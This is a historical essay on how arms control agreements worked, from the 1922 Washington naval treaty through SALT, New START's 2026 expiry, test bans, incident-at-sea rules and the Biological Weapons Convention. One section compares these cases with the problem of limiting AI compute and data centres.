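The United States, Britain and Japan had fought on the same side in the First World War, but by 1921 they were competing to build battleships. In 1916 Congress had approved ten battleships and six battlecruisers (faster ships with similar guns but thinner armour). Japan planned eight of each, and its navy was taking nearly a third of the government's budget. Britain had ordered four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons, larger than any warship afloat.

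In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries give up 66 ships, some built and some only begun or planned. The treaty that followed in February 1922 also included France and Italy. It set these limits on total tonnage:

| | US | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
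| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed not to start building any battleships for ten years.

The ratio was the hardest point for Japan. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defender's. With 70 per cent of American strength, Japan would face a fleet 1.43 times as strong as its own and could hope to hold out, but with 60 per cent it would face one 1.67 times as strong. Japan's delegates asked for 70 per cent, but American codebreakers were reading their telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60.

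In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. *The Purposes of Arms Control* treats this as an exchange in which the United States got the larger fleet and Japan got a stronger position near home.

Battleship building then slowed sharply. Of the 16 ships in its 1916 programme, the United States finished three as battleships and two as aircraft carriers, and got rid of the other 11. It commissioned no new battleship between December 1923 and April 1941. American naval spending fell from about $650 million in 1921 to about $330 million in 1923, though postwar demobilisation caused some of the drop.

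The treaty was only one reason the battleship race stopped. Congress was losing interest in paying for the 1916 programme, Britain had large war debts, and Japan could not have kept up its spending for long. Still, each government was reluctant to stop while the others continued, and the treaty let them stop together.

### The race moves to cruisers

The Washington treaty limited cruisers, the smaller warships that scout for a fleet and protect trade, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit their number. The naval powers soon began building cruisers up to those limits as their standard design. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this, mainly because Britain wanted many small cruisers and the United States wanted fewer large ones.

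The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed much of the gap. It allowed the United States 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12, limited destroyers and submarines, and extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept the new cruiser limits.

Designers found new gaps in the naval treaties. The London treaty classified cruisers by gun size, so Japan built large "light" cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns each, then replaced those guns with 8-inch ones after leaving the treaty. Germany, which had not signed the Washington treaty, began a small but heavily armed battleship in 1929, and France started a larger ship in response.

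The treaty shifted some of the competition from battleships to aircraft carriers. The United States and Japan each converted two unfinished battleship or battlecruiser hulls into carriers, as the treaty allowed. The two Japanese ships, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. By then the carrier was replacing the battleship as the most important warship, so the shift had been towards the more dangerous weapon.

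The naval treaties had no inspectors. Governments told one another when they started building a ship and how large it would be. A battleship took years to build in a very large yard, so naval attachés and newspapers could check whether it existed, but its weight was much harder to check. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that Germany and Japan both cheated on their naval commitments. The German battleship *Bismarck* was officially 35,000 tons but displaced nearly 42,000.

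Japan's withdrawal, rather than cheating, ended the system. Many Japanese officers had resented the lower ratio from the start, and the London treaty made them angrier. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had pushed the treaty through, and Hamaguchi died of his wounds the next year. As the military gained power, Japan demanded equality. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so. That November Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

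### Did restraint weaken the side that complied?

Defenders of the naval treaties point to about 15 years in which the three largest navies barely competed in battleships, the most expensive weapon of the time. The treaties also helped end the naval rivalry between Britain and the United States, which had looked serious in 1921.

Critics reply that the rivalry just shifted to other types of ships, and that the United States fell behind while Japan prepared for war. Japan built nearly everything the treaties allowed, and some of its ships were heavier than it admitted. Congress did not authorise building up to the treaty limits until 1934. American bases in the Philippines and Guam were weak when Japan attacked them in 1941.

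The slow American building is a poor argument against the treaty, because the treaty allowed the United States to build up to its limit. The promise about bases did restrict the United States directly, although Congress had shown little wish to pay for stronger ones. A race without limits might also have been worse for Japan than the treaty was. In 1940 Congress voted in a single law to enlarge the American fleet by about 70 per cent, which Japan could not match. By holding the United States to five ships for every three Japanese ones, the treaty gave Japan a better ratio than it could have achieved in an unrestricted race.

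The strongest criticism is that the treaty encouraged false confidence. A calm decade made it easy for American voters to neglect the navy, and the treaty could not reveal when Japan's intentions had changed. But Japan had to give two years' notice before leaving, and a battleship took several more years to finish. The United States therefore had time to respond, though it was slow to do so.

### Fewer new launchers, many more warheads

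The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem half a century later. The Soviet Union more than quadrupled its land-based long-range missiles between 1966 and 1971, while the United States stopped at 1,054. The two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969, and in May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements, known together as SALT I.

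The first, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of missile launchers (underground silos and submarine tubes) for five years. It left the United States with about 1,700 launchers and the Soviet Union with about 2,350, not counting some submarine tubes that each country could add by retiring older missiles. The United States accepted the smaller number because it had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and led in fitting several warheads to one missile.

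Engineers call these warheads multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, because each can fly to a different target. During the 1970s the United States put 550 missiles with three warheads each into silos that had held single-warhead missiles, adding 1,100 warheads without building new silos. It also converted 31 submarines, with 16 tubes each, to a missile that usually carried about ten warheads. The missiles in those 496 tubes could then reach nearly 5,000 targets instead of 496.

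These rounded American government estimates count warheads on long-range missiles and bombers.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| 1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| 1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 |
| 1977 | 8,500 | 4,000 |
| 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 |

Between 1972 and 1980 the American total rose by about 60 per cent, and the Soviet total more than doubled. So the activity the agreement limited did slow, while the two countries kept competing in what it left unrestricted.

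The agreement did not create that competition, since the United States had deployed its first MIRVs in 1970 and the table shows a steep rise before anyone signed. But negotiators left MIRVs out while a ban was still possible. In 1970 each side proposed a ban that protected its own position. Washington's covered testing and deployment but required inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse. Moscow's covered production and deployment but would have let it go on testing, because it had not yet caught up. Once both sides had MIRVs, a ban would have required them to give up weapons they had already paid for.

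The new warheads also made a first strike more tempting. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a missile in its silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker must use two missiles to destroy one. If each carries ten, a single missile can destroy five missiles and up to fifty warheads. A side that feared such an attack had more reason to launch early in a crisis.

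### Why limiting defences removed a reason to build

The second agreement of May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site.

In a secret letter of January 1967, quoted in Perkovich's *No Losers*, President Lyndon Johnson had explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why limiting missile defences could make people safer. Johnson said he was under pressure both to build missile defences and to greatly increase America's ability to get through Soviet ones. If he did, the Soviet Union would feel compelled to do the same, and both countries would pay "colossal costs" without becoming safer.

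A simple calculation shows the pressure. If a country wants 200 warheads to reach their targets and its rival's defences stop a share *i* of them, it needs

warheads needed = 200 / (1 − *i*)

A country that wants 200 missiles to reach their targets needs only 200 if its rival has no defences. It needs 400 if the defences stop half of them, and 1,000 if they stop 80 per cent. Planners cannot test a rival's defences, so they tend to assume that these work well. Even a poor defence can therefore cause a large build-up of missiles.

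The ABM Treaty removed this reason for building more warheads, but the count kept rising because other reasons remained. American officials had justified MIRVs partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, yet they kept deploying MIRVs after both countries had agreed to have almost no defences. The treaty succeeded most clearly in limiting the defences themselves. The Nixon administration had planned a dozen sites, but the United States completed only one, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months.

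This treaty's effect also depends on what each side would have built without it. In 1969 the Senate had approved money for the first phase of the American system only because the vice-president broke a tie. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, this persuaded the Defence Secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy that Congress would not pay for the full system soon. They then supported a strict limit because it would hold the Soviet Union to what Congress would allow the United States. Without a treaty, the United States might still have built little, while the Soviet Union might have built much more.

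Laird's side saw the treaty as temporary and insisted on keeping one site to gain experience, permission to test, freedom to do research and a right to withdraw. Officials who wanted a permanent limit pointed out that a complete ban would be easier to check, because any test would be a violation. The final text instead needed detailed rules on which radars and tests were allowed. Negotiators won domestic support by making the treaty less comprehensive, but this made compliance harder to verify.

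The treaty lasted for 30 years. The Soviet Union violated it by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, but later corrected the violation, as Perkovich notes. The United States left in 2002, although Russia was complying, because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia did not build up its arsenal at once, and the two countries agreed on further cuts that year. But *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia's nuclear modernisation is still motivated partly by fear that American defences will one day weaken its ability to retaliate.

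### Limits followed what each side could see

The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, so both sides relied mostly on satellites and other intelligence, according to *Arms Control* (2021), a paper by former Pentagon official Eric Edelman for CSBA, an American defence think tank. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines in harbour, but can't show how many warheads a missile carries. SALT I therefore limited launchers, even though the warheads would do the damage. It also banned each side from deliberately hiding launchers or interfering with the other's satellites.

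SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in 1979, partly solved this problem. Both countries could track each other's missile tests. If either had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, the treaty counted every missile of that type as a MIRV carrier, even if some carried only one warhead. This meant nobody had to look inside a missile to count it. The treaty also limited how many warheads each type could carry, with a maximum of ten for a new land-based missile.

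The US Senate never approved SALT II, partly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing. Each government nevertheless said it would not undercut the treaty as long as the other did not. The United States retired missile submarines to stay within the limits and did not deliberately exceed them until November 1986, nearly a year after the treaty would have expired. This is good evidence that a limit can work for years without legal force.

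But informal restraint achieved less than ratification would have. The treaty would have required the Soviet Union to cut about 250 launchers and bombers to reach the final ceiling, and the Soviets never made those cuts. Without a binding promise, each side was willing to refrain from building up its forces but not to reduce them.

Cuts came after Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspectors in the late 1980s. Under START I, signed in 1991, inspectors could check that a missile carried no more warheads than its owner had declared, so the treaty could limit warheads directly, to 6,000 by its counting rules. A 2002 treaty set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads, and New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550. By Perkovich's figures, total stockpiles fell from peaks of about 31,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads to roughly 4,000 each.

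Analysts dispute how much of that fall the treaties caused. Edelman argues in a paper for CSBA that it was relatively easy to agree on lower numbers once the Soviet Union had collapsed. Russia was also short of money. Before New START, Kristensen expected Russia to have less than a third of the missiles and bombers that START I allowed, and Russia was fitting more warheads to each missile to keep up. Perkovich thinks restraint can improve relations as well as result from better ones. The verification rules support that view, since neither side would have learned so much about the other's forces without them. Before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged 25,017 notifications, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

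Even the later limits left gaps. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. It did not cover tactical weapons, which are meant for shorter ranges, or warheads in storage.

In the United States, military leaders often support a treaty only if they get money for weapons it doesn't limit. Senator Stuart Symington complained in 1972 that the government was using SALT "to sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". The political bargain needed to pass a limit can therefore displace competition into other weapons, even if a rival does nothing.

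### What happened when New START expired

New START ended on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. The two countries had stopped checking each other's compliance much earlier. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and both countries stopped exchanging data.

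Russia seems to have kept roughly to the limits anyway. The US State Department was highly confident that Russia engaged in no large-scale activity above them in 2024, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia is still below the limits, but they estimate that its missiles alone carry about 1,600 warheads. That is over the warhead limit by too little to mean much, because Russia has published no figures since September 2022.

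In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for another year. Donald Trump called this "a good idea", but the treaty expired without a formal American answer, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then said Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a senior American arms control official, told an audience in Washington that he knew of no informal deal, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported. The US government later rejected the offer and called the treaty a "bad deal".

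One American objection to extending New START is that Russia had already stopped carrying out the treaty, so an extension would have bound only the United States (Schneider, 2026, *No Extension of the New START Treaty*). This objection is right about inspections and data exchanges, but much weaker on warheads, because Russia appears to have stayed at or near the limit.

Another objection is that New START did not limit tactical nuclear weapons, of which Russia has far more than the United States. The State Department's Thomas DiNanno called this an "intolerable disadvantage". But if the treaty had shifted the arms race to these weapons, Russia's stockpile should have grown, and American estimates of it have fallen from 2,000–4,000 about 15 years ago to no more than 2,000 now.

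The objection about China is stronger. China never joined the treaty, and its stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020 to a little over 600 warheads, according to the research group NTI. The Pentagon expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030. A limit the United States accepted when it had one large nuclear rival looks less attractive when it may soon have two. China still has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia and wants them to cut first.

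Both former parties could now expand their arsenals. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how many warheads each could add with its existing weapons. The times are approximate.

| Place | United States could add | Russia could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 | Months |
| Land-based missiles | About 400 | About 400 | Probably years |

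In July 2025, Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the United States had closed to comply with New START, for work after 1 March 2026. But the Federation of American Scientists notes that both countries designed their modernisation programmes around the treaty's limits, and that the American programme is already behind schedule. This helps explain why the limits may outlast the treaty for a while. Going far above them is expensive and would not give either side a decisive advantage because the other could still retaliate.

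The competition may shift again. The Pentagon is planning new guidance that puts more weight on tactical nuclear weapons and may weaken the case for more long-range ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). That might avoid a race in long-range weapons by encouraging one in tactical weapons.

Negotiations to replace New START have hardly begun. In September 2026 the Kremlin said that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contains no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Russia and the United States could take the smaller step of exchanging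 data without a treaty, as russianforces suggests in *Life after New START*, although inspections would need one.

### Where AI breaks the pattern

The nearest AI equivalent of a battleship or a missile silo is a large data centre full of advanced chips. Negotiators would be tempted to limit data centres because, like ships and launchers, they are expensive and hard to hide. But chips are only part of what makes a model capable. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, a fixed stock of chips could do eight times as much after three years.

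Improving training methods resembles putting more warheads on each missile, but AI is harder to limit. A new missile needed flight tests, which the other side could track, and SALT II based its counting rule on those tests. A better training method may need only some experiments on chips that a company already owns. Once the method works, engineers can use it in all their data centres, whereas the United States needed years to refit its submarines.

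Cheating on an AI agreement would also likely take less time. Japan could not have built a secret battle fleet in a few months, and a few hundred extra warheads would not have let either superpower escape retaliation. In Gan's model of an AI pause, by contrast, the response window is a year at most and keeps shrinking. If AI speeds up its own development, a violation as small as the ones the naval and nuclear treaties survived could matter much more.

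Negotiators would also struggle to agree on what counts as parity. The Washington treaty based its ratio on the fleets of 1921, which everyone could list. In AI, China is only months behind in released models but seems much further behind in compute. Beijing would probably resent a limit that fixed the compute ratio, much as Japanese admirals resented the five-to-three ratio, and a limit that ignored the compute gap would struggle to win support in Washington.

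Private companies built warships and missiles too, but governments were almost the only customers. When Hughes offered to scrap a battleship, his government could cancel the order and stop the work. AI companies own their data centres and sell to millions of customers, so a president who promised a limit would have to impose it on businesses that want to keep growing. Even shipbuilders resisted limits. In 1929 a lobbyist named William Shearer sued three American shipbuilding companies for fees he said they owed him, partly for his work against an agreement at the 1927 Geneva conference.

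## Test bans, accident prevention and the unchecked ban on germ weapons

The naval and missile treaties limited the weapons at the centre of a rivalry. Rivals have also made narrower agreements about where they may test a weapon, how close their ships may come to each other, or which short-range weapons their troops keep. These required less of each side, and most had little or no inspection. In 1972 governments banned germ weapons entirely, without inspection, and the Soviet Union never complied.

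### The test pause of 1958 to 1961

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 116 nuclear explosions, more than twice as many as the year before. Many people had come to fear fallout, the radioactive dust from above-ground tests. That March the Soviet government said it would stop testing if nobody else tested. That summer, experts from both sides concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a complete ban. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003). The pause had no treaty or inspectors, but none of the three countries carried out a full-scale test for nearly three years.

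When testing stopped, part of the arms race slowed. Both stockpiles kept growing, but designers made less progress on new warheads without tests, as Wellerstein (2021) explains in *An unearthly spectacle*.

On 10 July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists that he would resume testing that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev told him to leave politics alone. The Soviet Union announced the decision publicly on 30 August and began testing almost at once. On 30 October a Soviet bomber dropped the largest bomb ever exploded, with a yield of 50 megatons (50 million tons of TNT).

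Khrushchev resumed nuclear testing to look tough during a crisis over Berlin. His negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, gave another reason, saying the Soviet Union could not let the United States keep its lead in weapons development. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, had also been pressing for tests because they thought the pause was delaying American weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American history, records both Tsarapkin's argument and the Joint Chiefs'. A pause that freezes a gap in weapons development can therefore displease both the country that is behind, which wants to catch up, and the armed forces of the country that is ahead, which want to extend their lead.

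The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. The delay seems to have done it little harm. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought atmospheric tests would be useful but that the country would be safe without them.

The three countries carried out 228 tests in the four years from 1955 to 1958 and 246 in the next four, all of them in the last 16 months. Testing had been rising steeply before the pause, so without it the second total might have been much higher. The pause may therefore have prevented some tests, although the similar totals suggest that it only postponed them.

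### Why the ban left out underground tests

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can detect. An underground explosion mainly shakes the ground, and seismologists at the time could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year were enough and that any more would amount to spying.

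A misunderstanding made the dispute worse. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side thought Washington would accept two to four inspections a year, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept the offer he thought he had received, and Kennedy corrected him. By March 1963 the Americans were asking for seven. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* took this as a tacit admission that a ban needed only a few inspections.

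Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the Soviet Union had 70 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors could not tell which to visit first. If one of the tremors was a secret test, seven visits would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and three visits would have about 4 per cent. If ten were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 68 per cent with seven visits and 37 per cent with three. A few inspections would probably miss a single test but could expose a series, and weapons designers usually need a series of tests. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections were necessary.

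Soviet leaders had reason to fear inspections even if they did not plan to cheat. Inspectors might have exposed their exaggerated claims about Soviet nuclear weapons, a concern described in Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023). This is the transparency-security trade-off for the weaker side, since accurate inspections would have shown Washington how far ahead it was.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections, comparing American assurances to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but not the bacon. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil. They finished in ten days. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, took effect in October 1963 and forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and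 under water.

### Less fallout, more explosions

The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions* (1997) lists the tests by year. The next table adds up the tests by the three original parties.

| Years | Above ground or under water | Underground | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1958 | 278 | 22 | 21 |
| 1959–1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–1963 | 179 | 114 | 98 |
| 1964–1992 | 0 | 1,199 | 41 |

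The three countries stopped every kind of test that the treaty banned, then conducted twice as many tests underground as they had conducted in total before it. The United States had already begun moving its tests underground, and conducted 43 of its 47 tests there in 1963. The treaty changed Soviet practice more, because the Soviet Union had tested underground only twice before the treaty.

The United Nations committee on radiation estimates in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and fell below 0.006 in the 1990s. The peak was about a twentieth of the dose from natural sources, but fallout reached the whole world's population. In 1958 Sakharov calculated that each megaton exploded in the air would cause about 6,600 early deaths over the next 8,000 years.

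Fallout would have declined after the enormous tests of 1961 and 1962 in any case, but it would have risen again if the superpowers had kept testing above ground. France and China did not join the treaty and carried out 69 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. These were few enough that the treaty still achieved most of its purpose.

The treaty did slow weapons development in one area, very large bombs. In March 1963 the US Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, had set a formal requirement for a bomb with the highest yield that a B-52 could carry. Designers could not test such a bomb underground, because the fireball of a 50-megaton explosion has a radius of about three miles, deeper than any mine. Kennedy's government had to choose between giant bombs and the treaty. But giant bombs were awkward weapons anyway, and both countries turned to smaller warheads. They could test these underground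 and fit several on one missile. These smaller warheads multiplied under SALT I.

The treaty also had political drawbacks. Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support by promising a large programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese add that ending the most visible tests reduced public pressure for a complete ban. Governments did not finish negotiating one until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. It is hard to know whether a complete ban was possible in 1963, since the two sides had failed to agree on inspections for five years. Those who call the partial treaty a missed opportunity have to assume that one more year of fallout and protest would have led the two sides to agree.

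The treaty did show that the two enemies could reach an agreement and keep it, and it set a precedent for later agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Even the unratified complete ban seems to have influence. Only North Korea carried out announced nuclear tests from 1999 to October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

### Rules for ships that meet

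A few weeks before the test ban, Washington and Moscow had agreed to set up a direct line between their leaders. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials had waited anxiously for messages to be decoded and translated, according to RSIS (2023), a research institute in Singapore. The first hotline was a teleprinter rather than a telephone, so each government could write in its own language and leave translation to the other. During the Middle East war of 1967, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship. A message like that could stop the other side from mistaking a rescue for an attack, even though the hotline did not limit any weapons.

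The two navies had a more frequent problem. Their aircraft flew dangerously close to each other, their ships sometimes collided, and crews pointed weapons at one another. In March 1968 the United States proposed talks, which began in October 1971. The navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, lists its main rules:

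- Ships stay well clear of one another and follow the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions.
- They do not disrupt the other navy's formations or manoeuvre against it in busy shipping lanes.
- Ships on surveillance keep a safe distance from the ships they are watching.
- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes.

The agreement does not set any distances, so captains have to judge what is safe. During its first year, the navies worked out signals that let crews tell each other what their ships were about to do.

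Within two years, incidents fell from about one hundred a year to forty, according to Pedrozo (2012). The agreement was probably only part of the reason, because relations were also improving and American forces were leaving Vietnam, where the two navies had often operated close together. Later events are better evidence of the agreement's effect because they happened when relations were bad.

In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations against one American ship, the *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review meeting in protest. According to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, a Pentagon lawyer talked his superiors out of it by pointing out that the review was the place to complain about violations. The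 Americans went to Moscow but refused the lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept reminding them that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that the Americans raised patterns of Soviet harassment at these reviews "and those practices stopped". The Americans changed their behaviour too, after Soviet officers complained about how American fighters approached Soviet bombers. Both navies had a direct interest in the rules, because a captain who provokes a collision also endangers his own ship. Soviet officers also gained prestige from dealing with the US Navy as equals, according to an American delegate quoted in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016).

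The rules worked less well when a collision was deliberate policy. In 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea. The Soviet captains were enforcing that claim, which the Americans had come to challenge.

Neither navy shrank or stopped following the other. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* argues that the agreement did not relieve tension and "merely changed the form" of the contest. That description is fair, but it is a weak criticism, because two navies that compete without ramming each other are less likely to start a war by accident.

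### Why China does not answer the phone

The United States has tried to build similar arrangements with China, with poorer results. A 1998 maritime agreement borrowed many provisions from the Soviet one but left out its system of signals, the U.S. Naval Institute notes. In 2008 the two militaries agreed to set up a telephone link. According to The Standard's *It just rang*, each side can use it only to request a call, and the other has 48 hours or more to reply.

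China has often answered American calls during crises late or not at all. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry did not take the American ambassador's call for 12 hours, War on the Rocks reports. In 2022 America's defence secretary and top general could not reach their Chinese counterparts during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023 Beijing declined a call from the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, hours after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). Newspapers are more likely to report a refused call than a routine one, so these cases may exaggerate how often China fails to answer promptly, but they include several of the crises in which a call would have mattered most.

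China is reluctant because a reliable way to prevent accidents would make American military surveillance near its coast safer, and China would rather end it. It considers surveillance in the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast hostile and illegal, and its ships and aircraft harass the Americans to make it riskier and more expensive, according to the National Defense University. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023) quotes Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, as saying that China's military "has never been interested in these channels".

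The Soviet Navy, by contrast, sent its own ships all over the world to follow American ones, so it benefited from safety rules as much as the Americans did. China may come to see more value in such rules as its navy operates further from home. Chinese bureaucracy is another obstacle. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* points out that even the line between the two presidents involves a lengthy approval process on the Chinese side, and that using it can become a political signal. A channel for reporting AI incidents could fail for the same reasons, even with good equipment.

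### Thousands of warheads withdrawn without a treaty

By September 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up. President George H. W. Bush worried that Moscow might lose control of its nuclear weapons, especially the thousands of tactical ones spread among ordinary army units. The START I treaty on long-range weapons had taken nine years to negotiate, and Bush did not think he had that long.

On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and withdraw those on its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers and 450 long-range missiles off alert. He intended to do this however Moscow reacted, according to *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011). Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later (Klotz, Koch and Miller, *Unfinished Business*, 2011), and Boris Yeltsin extended them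 on behalf of Russia in January 1992. These pledges by each president, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, had no legal force and involved no inspections.

NTI estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service. The total American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979 in four years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016) attributes most of the cuts to the initiatives and the rest to START I.

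The American numbers are well established, but the Russian ones are not. The two sides never agreed on data, and they declared only what proportion of their weapons they would eliminate or store, according to UNIDIR's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons*. Yeltsin promised to eliminate half of the nuclear warheads for Russia's anti-aircraft missiles. Outsiders did not know how many there were in 1991, so they could not tell whether this would leave 500 or 1,500, or whether Russia ever finished.

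Both governments had reasons to make some of these cuts anyway. Nuclear artillery in West Germany lost its purpose after the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, dissolved. Paul Warnke, a former American arms negotiator, told the Los Angeles Times that Bush's move was very useful but "doesn't cost us a damn thing" (*Weapons Experts React Favorably*). The initiatives are therefore poor evidence that rivals will give up weapons they value, but better evidence that two governments that want the same thing can move quickly if neither waits for proof that the other is doing the same.

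### The ban the Soviet Union never kept

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germ weapons. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. The British draft had also covered research and provided for inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

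The United States renounced germ weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. At the end of 1971, with the treaty text complete, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its germ weapons programme. The Soviet Union violated the treaty from the day it took effect in March 1975. It hid part of the programme inside Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian business, where several thousand scientists and technicians worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

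An early clue came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials did not believe this, but they could not disprove it because they had no right to inspect the laboratory.

The proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes and defected to Britain in October 1989. His account led Bush and two British prime ministers to confront Gorbachev, according to Pasechnik's obituary in The Guardian (2001). Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. According to a National Defense University paper, much of what historians know about the programme's planning comes from interviews with Biopreparat scientists, who had heard about it from talkative military colleagues.

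The lack of inspections also left the Soviets without reassurance that the Americans were complying. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, said he had believed that the Americans were running a secret programme too, until he visited their former sites in late 1991 and found nothing. Inspections might not have changed the minds of the leaders who approved the Soviet expansion in 1971, but they would have made the expansion harder to justify to the people who carried it out.

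Defenders of the treaty argue that it made germ weapons illegitimate. NTI credits it with helping to deter countries from acquiring them for more than 30 years. The Soviet Union went to great trouble to hide its programme, which suggests that exposure would have harmed it. But it still kept the programme, and at least six other countries decided to develop germ weapons after the treaty, according to CISSM (2019). Some governments would surely have avoided germ weapons even without a treaty, since the weapons are hard to control and can infect the attacker's own troops.

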